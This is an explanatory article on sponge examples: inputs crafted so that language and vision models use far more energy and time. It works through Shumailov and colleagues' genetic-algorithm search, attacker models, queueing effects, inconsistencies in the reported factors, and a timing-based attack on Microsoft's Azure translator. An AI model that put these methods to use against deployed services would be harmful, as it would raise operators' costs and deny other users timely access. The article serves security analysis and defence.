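# Resource exhaustion attacks on machine-learning classifiers: sponge examples and malware scanners

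## What a resource exhaustion attack on a classifier is

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, a photograph as one of a thousand objects, or a Windows program as malicious or harmless. Most classifiers are now machine-learning models, which developers train on labelled examples. Running the trained model on a new input is called inference, and it uses time, electricity and memory at the operator's expense. In a resource exhaustion attack, the attacker sends inputs that need far more of these resources than ordinary ones. The system then slows down, becomes expensive to run or stops serving other people, even if every answer it gives is correct.

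The best-known inputs of this kind are sponge examples, which Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021) define in *Sponge Examples* as inputs designed to maximise a model's energy consumption and latency, the delay between a request and its answer. Some of the models they attacked are not strictly classifiers, such as a translation model, which writes a sentence rather than picking a class. The attack works the same way on both kinds of model.

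Later papers have sometimes narrowed the definition. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a paper on spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, describes sponge examples as inputs that increase the computing resources a run uses while leaving the predicted class unchanged. The original work doesn't require the class to stay the same. Its search procedures score a candidate input on the resources it uses, or on a proxy for them, and ignore the model's answer. An attacker may want to preserve the class to stay unnoticed, but doesn't need to if the only goal is to stall the server.

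### Two ways to make a classifier unavailable

Security engineers usually ask whether an attack harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) applies these terms to the classifiers inside security products. An attacker breaks confidentiality by using queries to extract private information, such as a working copy of the model. Integrity fails when a malware detector labels a malicious file benign, and availability fails when people can no longer use the system normally.

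The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly the same scheme in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It replaces "confidentiality" with "privacy" because researchers in the field use "privacy" for both stolen model details and leaked training data. It defines an availability attack as one that disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to the service. This definition covers sponge examples because access must be timely, so a correct answer that comes too late also counts as a failure.

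Rosenberg and colleagues then divide availability attacks into two types, subversion and resource exhaustion. In a subversion attack, the attacker tricks the classifier into blocking legitimate users. They cite work from 2006 in which attackers generated malicious network sessions that shared many features with regular traffic, so that the system came to classify legitimate sessions as malicious and block them. The classifier runs at its usual speed but gives wrong answers. In a resource exhaustion attack, the answers may all be right, but legitimate users lose access because the attacker's inputs have used up the machine's resources. Making the classifier more accurate would therefore not prevent resource exhaustion, though it would help against subversion.

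Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) write in the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* that nobody had fully considered the triad for deep neural networks until Shumailov and colleagues turned to availability. That is fair for resource exhaustion, but subversion attacks on learning systems were more than a decade old by then.

In 2021 Rosenberg and colleagues found that resource exhaustion attacks were very common in ordinary computer security but not among adversarial attacks on security classifiers. They expected such attacks on classifiers to become more common, and pointed to sponge examples, which they said take 10 to 200 times the resources of a regular sample to process.

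These attacks have no settled name. NIST calls them "energy-latency attacks". *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, matches that term to "Cost Harvesting" in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The ATLAS name emphasises the victim's bill, which attackers can target when a company sells access to a model. Shumailov and colleagues point out that such companies can charge per query because they have carefully modelled the average efficiency of their hardware. A customer whose queries each needed fifty times the average computation would still pay the average price. A limit on requests per minute would not catch that customer, because the extra work is inside each request.

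Sponge examples make a classifier use extra resources at inference. An attacker with access to the training data or the model's weights can tamper with the model beforehand so that even ordinary inputs use more resources, but most people who send inputs to a classifier do not have that access.

Attacks of this general type are much older than those on neural networks. A zip bomb is a small archive that unpacks into an enormous quantity of data. Algorithmic complexity attacks exploit programs that are fast on typical data but slow on certain rare inputs. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) describes attacks on hash tables, which use a short calculation to choose a bucket for each item. If every item lands in the same bucket, the program has to scan all of them at each insertion. The programming language Perl took 6,506 seconds to insert about 90,000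 strings chosen to collide, and less than 2 seconds to insert strings that did not collide in that version. Bro, a network intrusion detector, used 44.5 minutes of processor time on some 64,000 hostile packets and 0.86 minutes on random packets. *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, a page of programming advice, adds sorting routines and regular expressions to the list of targets. A sponge example differs from the strings in the Perl attack because it takes a lot of computation by itself. The delay in Perl came from the number of strings in one bucket, and doubling that number would have quadrupled the total time.

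### Why inputs of one size can differ in cost

Longer texts make a model do more work, so Shumailov and colleagues hold the number of characters or pixels fixed. They also keep every value within its normal range, then examine how much the model's resource use can still vary. They call the difference between the average case and the worst case the energy gap. The cost factor, written k below, is the resource use of an attack input divided by that of an ordinary input of the same size.

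The physics starts from a simple product:

E = (P_static + P_dynamic) × t

Here E is energy and t is running time. The chip draws static power whenever it is on, and dynamic power rises with the share of its circuits that are busy. An input can therefore increase energy use by keeping the chip busier or making it run for longer. It may also heat the chip or change its clock speed, but Shumailov and colleagues treat those as side effects and target activity and time.

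For one pass through a network, activity and time depend mostly on how many arithmetic operations the input requires and how often the chip fetches data from memory. Fetching data uses far more energy than arithmetic. In their simulated chip, Shumailov and colleagues assume that fetching one 32-bit value from main memory takes 1,950 picojoules and multiplying two numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, so one fetch uses as much energy as about 527 multiplications.

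Why would either count change when the size of the input does not? One reason is zeros. Many networks contain units that replace every negative value with zero, and some specialised chips skip multiplications by zero and compress the zeros in memory traffic. An input that leaves fewer zeros inside the network removes part of that saving. (The share of zeros is the network's activation sparsity.)

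The number of passes can also change, and that matters more. A translation model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it runs again for each token it writes until it produces an end marker. Two sentences of equal length can split into different numbers of tokens and lead to outputs of very different lengths. Other networks have early exits, where they can return an answer for an easy input without running the remaining layers, and an attacker can craft inputs that never trigger these exits. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list other quantities that attackers have learned to increase, including the number of candidate objects an object detector must sort through and the numerical precision at which a model computes.

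Nearly all of these are optimizations that engineers introduced to reduce average resource use, and they don't reduce the worst case. A network that performs the same operations on every image of a given size, on hardware that does not skip zeros, has almost no gap between the average and the worst case, so its k will be close to 1 whatever the attacker tries.

### What the attacker knows, and how to measure the cost

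Shumailov and colleagues consider three kinds of attacker. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can estimate how much time or energy an input will take without submitting it. A black-box attacker knows neither, but can query the model as often as they like and time its answers or measure its energy use remotely. A blind attacker can't take these measurements, and has to reuse sponge examples found on another model and hope they transfer. Vassilev and colleagues' white-box attacker also has the training data, and their black-box category covers attackers with minimal or no knowledge, so it would include blind attackers. The three-way division is more useful for resource exhaustion because it separates blind attackers from those who can time the model's answers and use the timings to improve an input step by step.

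None of these attackers has physical access to the hardware, and none faces a limit on the rate of queries. Assuming no limit favors the black-box attacker. Rosenberg and colleagues note that cloud security services charge for each query and may stop responding to a computer that sends suspiciously many. They also say that attackers rarely have white-box knowledge of a security product in practice, though they can sometimes get it from an insider or by reverse engineering the model first.

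The energy and time a classifier uses are hard to measure reliably. Shumailov and colleagues recorded running times and read the energy counters that Nvidia provides for its graphics processors (GPUs) and Intel's equivalent for ordinary processors. They also simulated a specialised chip, counting operations and memory accesses and converting the counts into energy. The simulator gives the same result every time, but it relies on assumed energy use per operation and does not estimate running time. Physical measurements are less consistent. Runs on a GPU are often too short for the counters to resolve, time readings vary with the state of the hardware, and energy and latency sometimes differed by up to a factor of ten between two servers with similar configurations.

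The factor k means little without its unit. On one language-understanding task with inputs of 50 characters, the same set-up gave a k of about 27 in GPU energy, 21 in GPU time and 14 in energy on the simulated chip. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* measures estimated energy per inference on Loihi-1, a research chip for spiking networks, so a k of 14 in that paper would not describe the same damage as a k of 14 in GPU time.

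### What a few expensive inputs do to the average

An operator sees a mixture of ordinary and hostile inputs. Let an ordinary input cost 1, and suppose that a share p of all inputs are attack inputs costing k each. The mean cost per input is then

(1 − p) × 1 + p × k = 1 − p + pk

which is the same as 1 + p(k − 1). Three values of k matter for the cases that follow. The top of the range that Rosenberg and colleagues quote is 200. The increase that Shumailov and colleagues frequently found on text models is about 30, and the largest they report for image models, on the simulated chip, is 1.03.

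| Share of attack inputs (p) | k = 1.03 | k = 30 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00003 | 1.029 | 1.199 |
| 1% | 1.0003 | 1.29 | 2.99 |
| 10% | 1.003 | 3.9 | 20.9 |

If 1% of inputs are hostile, the operator's resource use roughly triples at k = 200, rises by 29% at k = 30, and rises by an unnoticeable 0.03% at k = 1.03. To double the mean resource use per input, an attacker needs a 1/(k − 1) share of traffic, which is about 0.5% at k = 200 and 3.4% at k = 30. Doubling is impossible at k = 1.03, because even a stream made up entirely of attack inputs would use only 3% more resources.

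The formula is about right for an electricity bill or a battery, but it can be badly wrong for delay because requests wait in line behind one another. Suppose a single machine handles requests in order of arrival, requests arrive at random, and ordinary ones keep it busy 20% of the time. By the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result of queueing theory, the average wait is proportional to the mean of the squared processing times, so rare, very slow requests have a large effect. Before the attack, the average wait is an eighth of one ordinary processing time. If 1% of the requests now take 200 times as long, the wait rises to about 100 ordinary processing times, roughly 800 times what it was, while the mean processing time only triples. If those requests take 30 times as long (k = 30), the wait grows about elevenfold.

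When work arrives faster than a machine can finish it, the backlog has no stable average size and grows until the machine can no longer hold it. Crosby and Wallach observed this in Bro. Its capacity fell from about 1,200 packets a second to 24, its queues filled, and the operating system began discarding traffic that Bro had never examined. Hostile packets sent at less than the speed of a dial-up modem made Bro miss 71% of its incoming traffic.

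Time limits restrict how much an attack can raise the mean processing time. If the operator stops work on any input that has taken five times the ordinary time, then k cannot exceed 5, and attack inputs that make up 1% of the total can raise the mean to at most 1.04 times the ordinary time. The operator still has to decide what to do with the unfinished inputs.

Batching, in which a GPU processes several inputs together, can make an attack more or less harmful. Suppose a service processes requests in batches of 32 and releases each batch only when its slowest request has finished. If 1% of requests are attack inputs (p = 1%), about 27% of batches contain at least one, and it delays every other request in its batch. A service that returned each request as soon as it finished would spread far less of the delay. Shumailov and colleagues processed one input at a time, so their measurements do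 not show how much an attack would slow either kind of service.

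## Sponge examples on text models and the figure of 10 to 200 times

The figure of 10 to 200 times comes from experiments on text that Shumailov and colleagues published in June 2020. In May 2021 they replaced the paper with a longer version, whose abstract gives a factor of about 30. The attack is the same in both versions. The biggest change is in the resources used to process an ordinary sentence. For one grammar task, that amount is more than a hundred times higher in the 2021 version, while the extra resources used by a sponge example are nearly the same.

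### How a text of fixed length can cost more

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens using a fixed dictionary of common words and fragments. A common word usually becomes one token and a rare word becomes several. A string with no multi-character match in the dictionary is split into single characters. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with "Athazagoraphobia", the fear of being forgotten, which has 16 characters and splits into four tokens: "ath", "az", "agor" and "aphobia". One typing error increases the count to seven. Replacing every second letter with a slash produces 16 tokens, one per character.

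| Text (16 characters) | Tokens | Comparisons in attention | Attention cost, relative | Other work, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athazagoraphobia | 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Athazagoraphpbia | 7 | 49 | 3.1 | 1.75 |
| A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/ | 16 | 256 | 16 | 4 |

The last three columns follow from the design of the models. All the text models in these experiments are Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. In each layer of a Transformer, an operation called attention compares every token in the text with every token, including itself, so n tokens need n² comparisons, and four times as many tokens need sixteen times as many comparisons.

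Attention is only a small part of the work at these lengths, though. Each token also passes through large weight matrices, and that work grows in proportion to n. In a standard layer of width d, the matrices take about 12d² multiplications per token and attention takes about 2nd. With 16 tokens and a common width of 1,024, attention accounts for roughly 0.3% of the total, so the slashes multiply the arithmetic by about 4 rather than 16. Attention would take as many multiplications as the matrices only at around 6,000 tokens.

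Energy use on the simulated chip fits this. In the 2020 version, processing random strings of 15 characters on a grammar task took 69.72 millijoules (mJ), and processing random strings of 100 characters took 452.49 mJ. Energy use therefore rose 6.5 times when the length rose 6.7 times.

A classifier usually runs its network once per text, so the attacker can only add input tokens. A translation model runs once for each token it generates, each time processing the input and the output so far. The attacker can therefore also look for an input that keeps the model from generating the end marker.

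According to Shumailov and colleagues, the computation in this loop is proportional to the product of four numbers: the input tokens, the output tokens, and the widths of the vectors that represent each. An input can change only the two token counts, because training fixes the widths, although the paper lists them among the things an attacker could increase. Suppose an attack input has four times the usual number of input tokens and leads to eight times the usual output. By this formula, the computation rises 32-fold. In practice it should rise between 8-fold and 32-fold, because part of the work for each output token doesn't depend on the length of the input. Very long outputs add further computation, since each new token also attends to all the output before it.

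### The genetic algorithm

Shumailov and colleagues search for such inputs with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidates and breeds new ones from the best. The pool starts as random strings of the chosen length. The program runs every string through the model, scores it by the resources the model uses to process it, and keeps the highest-scoring 10% as parents. To make a child, it joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another (crossover), then changes some of the words at random (mutation). In their illustration, "availability" and "exploitation" produce "avail tation", which mutates into "avail nation". The program then scores the children in the same way and repeats the cycle.

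The program had no instructions about tokenisers, yet it soon began to insert backslashes that broke words into more tokens. But two ordinary characters could still end up next to each other where the two halves met, which wasted a little of the available length. Shumailov and colleagues made the program swap the two halves some of the time, which improved the results slightly.

The results in this section are for a white-box attacker, who scores each string by counting the operations it triggers, excluding those a chip could skip because a value is zero. This count estimates energy use without measurement noise. Even with white-box access, the attacker doesn't use the network's gradients, as one can with images, because a letter can't be changed by a small amount.

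Shumailov and colleagues note in a footnote that a white-box attacker with the tokeniser's dictionary could design the worst possible sequence of tokens directly, but they chose to assume nothing about the dictionary. The factors they report are therefore the highest that one search method found, and the true worst case could be higher.

For the language tasks, the 2020 version used a pool of 100 strings and ran the search for 100 rounds, or about 10,000 evaluations. The 2021 version used 1,000 strings and 1,000 rounds, or about a million evaluations. Most searches had levelled off within 100 rounds, so the larger search improved the results only slightly. It certainly didn't weaken the attack, so it doesn't explain why the headline figure fell. Large pools also strained the hardware, several times heating a GPU past the temperature at which it slows itself down and sometimes crashing its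 drivers.

### Results by task

The 2021 version covers three language-understanding tasks and four translators. For the understanding tasks, Shumailov and colleagues used RoBERTa, a widely used language model that developers adapt to classification. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. In MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In WSC, the Winograd Schema Challenge, it identifies what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The translators all work from English, with one model for French, two for German and one for Russian.

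The table gives cost factors on a GPU. "Natural" text, the baseline with a factor of 1, comes from each task's own test data.

| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 15 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| CoLA | 30 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| CoLA | 50 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 1.27 |
| MNLI | 15 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| MNLI | 30 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.03 |
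| MNLI | 50 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 1.30 |
| WSC | 15 | 3.15 | 8.89 | 5.51 |
| WSC | 30 | 7.48 | 16.13 | 11.04 |
| WSC | 50 | 13.50 | 26.64 | 20.56 |
| English to French | 15 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 3.89 |
| English to German (2016 task) | 15 | 1.55 | 27.84 | 24.18 |
| English to German (2018 task) | 15 | 1.36 | 30.81 | 26.49 |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.76 | 26.43 | 22.85 |

CoLA and MNLI, the ordinary text classifiers in this list, have the lowest figures. Sponge examples multiply their energy use by 1.1 to 2.2 and their running time by at most 1.3. At 15 and 30 characters, the sponge examples took about as long as natural sentences and in some rows slightly less, which is presumably noise. A GPU handles many tokens in parallel, so a few dozen more make little difference to a short run. By the averaging formula, an attacker who wants to double a server's mean energy per text at k = 2.16 has to supply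 86% of the traffic.

Shumailov and colleagues expect the effect to be much stronger on longer texts. The CoLA and MNLI factors do rise with length, but RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, and many systems built on such models drop the rest. An ordinary article that reaches this limit takes as much computation as a sponge example that reaches it, so as texts get longer, the factor should rise at first and then fall back towards 1.

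WSC uses the same RoBERTa model and reaches 26.6. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that the differences between tasks come from the details of each task and from the dictionaries. WSC may have a more specific explanation. Systems for this task commonly score each noun phrase that the pronoun might refer to, and they process a separate copy of the text for each phrase. If a longer garbled string seems to contain more noun phrases, the system processes more copies as well as longer ones, and resource use should grow roughly with the square of the length. The 2020 measurements come fairly close to this. On WSC, random strings of 100 characters took 32 times as many resources to process as random strings of 15 characters, and the square of the length ratio is 44. If this explanation is right, WSC is vulnerable because the number of copies depends on the text, which isn't the case for a plain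 classifier.

Translation gives the highest factors. With the 2018 German model, a natural input of 15 characters took about 28 joules and 0.27 seconds, and a sponge example of the same length took about 875 joules and 7.25 seconds. The paper's table labels its times as milliseconds, but they match times given in seconds elsewhere in the paper. In every row of the table, the factor for energy was 1.1 to 1.7 times the factor for time. Shumailov and colleagues connect this with hardware that draws energy only when there is useful work to do. The factor for time is the relevant one for delay, and its highest value is 26.5.

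The sponge examples for the 2016 German model probably all made the translator reach a maximum output length, which translation software normally has. On the simulated chip, they used 48,446.29 mJ on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06 mJ, while natural text used 1,572 mJ on average, with a standard deviation of about 302 mJ. The figures for different sponge examples could hardly agree to about one part in a million unless each example made the translator run for the same number of steps. Shumailov and colleagues don't discuss this. If this explanation is right, the factor of about 30 is close to the maximum output length divided by the length of an ordinary translation, and a system with twice the limit would have shown a factor of 60 or more. The French translator's sponge examples varied much more in energy use (8,494 mJ on average, with a standard deviation of 166 mJ), so the search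 probably never reached the limit there.

The summary figures in the 2021 version are a little imprecise. The text gives the attacker's best case as 26 times, but the table beside it includes a figure of 30.8. According to the abstract, sponge examples "frequently" raise both energy and latency by a factor of 30, but only one of the thirteen rows exceeds 30 in GPU energy and none does in GPU time.

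### Why random text is already costly

An attacker can get most of a sponge example's effect on a classifier by typing random characters, without any search. On CoLA at 50 characters, random text uses 86% more energy than natural text, and sponge examples use 106% more. For MNLI the figures are 95% and 116%. Developers fill a tokeniser's dictionary with the fragments that occur most often in real text, so real text splits into few tokens. A random string contains few of these fragments and splits into nearly one token per character, which leaves little for the search to improve.

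Shumailov and colleagues compare this to barrage jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out radio signals by broadcasting noise across a wide band. The comparison also implies that a classifier can receive such inputs when no one is attacking it. For example, encoded data pasted into a form would have much the same effect as random text.

For translation into German, random text takes only 1.4 to 1.6 times as much energy to process as natural text, while sponge examples take about 28 to 31 times as much. Although a random string adds input tokens, the translator usually still stops soon, and only occasionally keeps going. On the simulated chip, the energy used by the 2016 German model on random strings averaged 2,476 mJ, with a standard deviation of 1,587 mJ, so a few strings must have taken far more than the rest. The genetic algorithm needs these rare strings so that it can keep them and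 breed new candidates from them.

### Where the figure of 10 to 200 came from

According to the abstract of the 2020 version, the attack increased the energy consumption of "established vision and language models" by a factor of 10 to 200. The paper's main results show an increase of 1 to 3% for vision models, so the range can only describe language models. An appendix lists 19 combinations of language task and length, and 15 of them have an energy factor of 10 or more. The other four are two short lengths of MNLI and two of French translation.

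The upper end comes from a single row of that appendix, where WSC at 40 characters has an energy factor of 197.42. The introduction rounds this to 200. The main table omits that length and peaks at 157.49, for WSC at 100 characters. The largest slowdown, 69.83 times, is also for WSC at 100 characters. All the energy factors above 100 are for WSC, except one for CoLA at 100 characters.

These factors come from the energy use of a simulated chip, although the column heading and caption refer to GPU energy. For example, for WSC at 40 characters, the simulated chip used 9,345.28 mJ on sponge examples and 47.34 mJ on natural text, a ratio of 197.4. Shumailov and colleagues did read the GPU's energy counter, but for the language-understanding tasks they printed only one reading per row, with no reading for natural text to compare it with. The WSC factor also uses only the tenth of the final pool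 that consumed the most energy. With the average of the whole pool, it would be 136.

The time column shows that these energy factors could not have held on the GPU. For CoLA at 100 characters, the table lists 123.42 times the energy but only 3.82 times the GPU time. Energy is power multiplied by time, so the GPU would have had to draw about 32 times its usual power during the attack. The card used in these experiments had a limit of 250 watts, so an ordinary run would have had to draw less than 8 watts.

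The team announced the paper on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security blog, and wrote that confusing inputs could slow language systems down "over 100 times". No slowdown in the 2020 tables exceeds 70 times. The closing pages of the 2020 version also say that the worst case takes more than 100 times as much time and energy as the average case. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues changed that sentence to "dozens of times more energy".

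### Why the factor fell

The two versions share several tasks and input lengths, so one can directly compare their figures for the simulated chip's energy use. The table shows the energy in millijoules for 15-character inputs. The 2020 sponge figures are for the tenth of the pool that used the most energy.

| Task | Natural, 2020 | Sponge, 2020 | Factor, 2020 | Natural, 2021 | Sponge, 2021 | Factor, 2021 |
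|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 4.30 | 87.11 | 20.3 | 504.93 | 583.56 | 1.16 |
| MNLI | 12.88 | 89.96 | 7.0 | 509.19 | 586.43 | 1.15 |
| WSC | 14.48 | 2,152.67 | 148.6 | 510.84 | 2,454.89 | 4.8 |
| English to German (2016) | 18.19 | 542.35 | 29.8 | 1,571.59 | 48,446.29 | 30.8 |

In the CoLA row, a sponge example costs 83 mJ more than a natural sentence in 2020 and 79 mJ more in 2021. The attack adds almost the same amount of energy in both versions, but the cost of the natural sentence goes from 4.30 to 504.93 mJ. If b is the natural cost and a the extra cost of the attack, the factor is

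k = 1 + a/b

Adding about 80 mJ multiplies energy use by about 20 when the baseline is 4.30 mJ and by about 1.16 when it is 505 mJ.

Shumailov and colleagues don't explain the new baseline, and they describe the simulator in the same words in both versions. But the increase in the tables is nearly constant. For natural text on MNLI, the 2021 energy use is higher by 496.31 mJ at 15 characters, 496.34 mJ at 30 and 496.23 mJ at 50. For natural text on WSC at 15 characters, it is higher by 496.36 mJ. The figures for random strings on CoLA and MNLI rose by between 496 and 497 mJ at all three lengths. It looks as if the 2021 simulator adds about 496 mJ each time RoBERTa runs, whatever the text.

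Reading the model's weights from memory could plausibly account for this energy. The simulator assigns 1,950 picojoules to each value read, so 496 mJ corresponds to about 255 million values. The larger of the two standard RoBERTa models has around 355 million parameters, so 496 mJ is the right order of magnitude for reading most of the model once. A chip that cannot hold the whole model has to read the weights from memory on every run, even for a single word.

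Translation fits the same explanation. A translator runs its network once for each output token, so a fixed overhead per run raises the totals for long and short outputs in the same proportion. In the German row, both figures are nearly 90 times higher in 2021 than in 2020, but the factor between them is about 30 in both years. The fall from 200 to 30 therefore happened entirely in the language-understanding tasks, which left translation with the highest result.

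The new energy accounting may predate the 2021 revision. In the 2020 version, the table on transferring attacks between models lists a simulated energy use of 1,360 mJ for natural inputs to the 2016 German translator, while the main table lists 18.19 mJ for what seems to be the same task. Shumailov and colleagues kept the transfer table unchanged in 2021. They may have corrected the simulator for the transfer experiments first and for the other tasks later, but this is a guess.

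Adding 496.3 mJ to the 2020 figures tests the fixed-cost explanation. It gives WSC at 15 characters a factor of 5.2, close to the 4.8 in the 2021 version. The headline factor of 197 falls to 18, and CoLA at 100 characters falls from 123 to 2. WSC at 100 characters falls from 157 to 45, which is still well above 30. The 2021 table stops at 50 characters, so part of the fall in the headline figure comes from leaving out the longest inputs.

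The 2020 figures for CoLA have another problem. Processing natural text takes 4.30 mJ at every length from 15 to 100 characters, while the energy for random text rises steadily by about 4.5 mJ per character. A natural sentence of 100 characters can't plausibly take less energy than a single random character. Whatever caused the error, the CoLA factor grew from 20 to 123 only because the sponge examples became longer while the baseline stayed at 4.30 mJ.

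The GPU measurements support the later accounting. In 2021, a natural CoLA sentence of 15 characters used 2,866 mJ on the GPU and a sponge example used 3,170 mJ, or 1.11 times as much. The 2021 simulator gave a similar ratio of 1.16, whereas the 2020 simulator gave 20.3.

The fixed overhead cannot explain why the slowdowns shrank, since Shumailov and colleagues timed those on a real GPU. For WSC, sponge examples of 30 characters took 19 times as long as natural text in 2020 and 11 times in 2021. Differences in the hardware's state or in the sample of natural sentences could account for this. The German translator's results show how much such differences can matter. Its sponge examples took 41 times the GPU energy and 43 times the GPU time of natural sentences in the transfer table, but 28 and 24 times in the main 2021 table. The sponge examples' simulated energy use agrees to within 1 mJ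 between the two tables, but the natural sentences used less energy in the transfer table. So 30 times is not quite the maximum even within the 2021 paper.

The old range kept appearing after the revision. Rosenberg and colleagues repeated it in their 2021 survey of attacks on security classifiers. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, still lists the paper by Shumailov and colleagues with the revision's date, 12 May 2021, above the 2020 abstract, which gives the "factor of 10 to 200".

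### One text at a time, or many

The low factors for CoLA and MNLI apply when a machine processes one text at a time. A busy server usually processes many together, which could make a classifier more vulnerable than the 2021 table suggests. If the fixed 496 mJ is the energy needed to read the weights, a server that handles 32 texts in a batch uses it once for all of them, or about 15.5 mJ per text. Without this fixed energy, the simulated chip uses about 15 mJ on a natural CoLA sentence of 50 characters and about 284 mJ on a sponge example. Adding the 15.5 mJ share to each gives a factor of nearly 10, compared with 1.53 for a text processed alone.

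That estimate is probably too high. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so a string with one token per character should need about four times as much processing as a sentence of the same length, before counting any fixed overhead. The simulator's figures imply a ratio of 19. With a ratio of four, the same calculation gives a factor of about 3.5. A GPU's fixed overhead also differs from that of the simulated chip, so only a measurement on a batched server could show how much extra processing an attacker can force on a text classifier.

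## Sponge attacks without access to the model: the Azure translator test

The translation results so far came from a search that counted operations inside the model, which an outsider can't do. Shumailov and colleagues also tried the attack with only a measurement of time or energy, then with no measurement at all, and finally on Microsoft's commercial translation service. They report slowing Microsoft's service by a factor of 6,000. This is by far the largest slowdown in their paper, but also the least certain, because it depends on a one-millisecond baseline that is hard to believe.

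### Searching with a clock or an energy meter

The black-box attack uses the same genetic algorithm, but scores each string by the GPU time or energy needed to process it. Shumailov and colleagues compared the time and energy versions with the white-box search on an English-to-French translator, using strings of 15 characters and a pool of 1,000. Both versions found strings that took more resources to process. These strings also used more energy on the simulated chip, even though neither version had measured energy there. At a conference in 2021, Shumailov and colleagues said that the attack worked equally well whether it optimised operations, energy or latency. That makes sense, since all three rise with the number of tokens.

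The comparison covers only 50 rounds. The best tenth of the strings reached at most about 22,000 mJ of GPU energy, roughly half of what the white-box search reached on French after 1,000 rounds.

Energy was a steadier signal than time. A GPU that heats up lowers its clock speed, so the same string takes longer to process but the chip draws less power. These two changes partly cancel in an energy measurement, while a time measurement includes the whole delay. But when a GPU became hot enough to slow down sharply, Shumailov and colleagues found that total energy use rose, because the extra time outweighed the lower power.

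Because response times are noisy, a genetic algorithm may keep a string that was slow only by chance and discard a better one. A remote attacker usually has to rely on timing anyway, because a customer of a cloud service can't read the energy counters on the provider's machines.

### Reusing sponge examples from another model

To test a blind attack, Shumailov and colleagues ran the white-box search on the 2016 English-to-German translator for 100 rounds, then gave the resulting strings to three other translators. They ran the tests on the simulated chip, a GPU and an ordinary processor (CPU). The table gives the strings' resource use as a multiple of that for natural text, and its last row gives the results for the original translator.

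| Target model | Simulated energy | GPU time | GPU energy | CPU time | CPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 2.52 | 3.27 | 2.81 | 1.95 | 2.18 |
| English to German (2018) | 1.93 | 1.64 | 1.75 | 2.38 | 2.54 |
| English to Russian | 2.34 | 3.03 | 2.68 | 2.01 | 2.04 |
| English to German (2016) | 35.62 | 42.98 | 40.94 | 26.20 | 33.61 |

Sponge inputs multiply resource use by 1.64 to 3.27 on other models, compared with 26 to 43 on the original model. If each sponge input used 2.5 times the resources of a normal request, an attacker would have to supply two-thirds of all traffic to double the mean resource use per request.

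Changing the hardware weakens the attack much less than changing the model does. The number of tokens a translator outputs depends on the model and the text, so a string that produces a very long output on one machine will do so on any other.

Shumailov and colleagues call the increases on other models significant, but random text increases energy use about as much. On the simulated chip, the French translator used 3,648 mJ on the transferred strings and the Russian one used 3,875 mJ. Both used more on random strings of 15 characters, at 4,962 and 5,380 mJ respectively. Only the 2018 German translator used more energy on the transferred strings than on random ones (2,909 mJ against 2,319). The paper doesn't state the length of the transferred strings, but it was probably also 15 characters, since the original model's energy use on them almost exactly matches its 15-character result.

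An attacker without access to the model would therefore have done almost as well with random text. The transferred strings presumably still split into many tokens, as random text does, but the way they keep a translator from ending its output seems specific to the model on which the search ran. This effect may carry over slightly between two models that both produce German, but one case is weak evidence.

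### The test on Microsoft's service

The Azure test was a black-box attack. The team paid for the service and sent only well-formed requests. Each search used a pool of 500 strings of 50 characters and ran for 50 rounds, scoring every string by how long the service took to answer. The team ran four consecutive searches to check that the result was repeatable and that Microsoft wasn't slowing down their account. Four searches of this size take 100,000 queries. Shumailov and colleagues report about 200,000 queries across all their experiments and testing.

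To limit the harm, the researchers sent one string at a time, worked at night in the data centre's time zone, when cooling is easier and energy is cheaper, and used 50 characters although the service accepted 10,000. Sending strings one at a time also makes a search slow. A search of 25,000 queries takes about seven hours if each answer takes one second, and nearly 42 hours if each takes six. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues note that black-box searches can become prohibitively long, partly because the target slows down as the attack succeeds.

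All four searches found strings that took far longer to translate than ordinary sentences, up to six seconds. The processing times Azure reported also rose, so network delays can't be the whole explanation. Some of the 50-character inputs produced translations thousands of characters long. This is the best evidence that the attack worked, because it suggests the same mechanism that made the German translators need so much computation, generating very long outputs. Azure also gave these translations confidence scores above 0.9, so a filter that rejected low-confidence answers would not have caught them.

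The attacker doesn't pay for the extra output. According to Microsoft's *Service limits*, the company charges for each character a customer submits, counted once for each target language.

Within each search, the longest response time repeatedly rose and fell, which had not happened on the team's own hardware. Shumailov and colleagues suspect that Azure was caching translations. If the genetic algorithm resent a successful string in a later round, a cache would return the stored translation almost at once. The string would then score low, and the search would have to find a replacement.

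The researchers did not know whether Azure used a cache, and noise could produce a similar pattern. A string that happened to arrive at a busy moment would be slow once and then return to an ordinary time. Resending slightly altered copies of each slow string would help to separate these explanations. The copies would not be in the cache, so many of them should also be slow if caching caused the pattern, while copies of a string that was slow by chance should be fast.

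### How large the slowdown was

The factor of 6,000 is the longest response time in any of the searches (six seconds) divided by the mean for natural text (one millisecond). Comparing a maximum with a mean inflates the factor somewhat, since the slowest of 500 ordinary requests also takes longer than the average.

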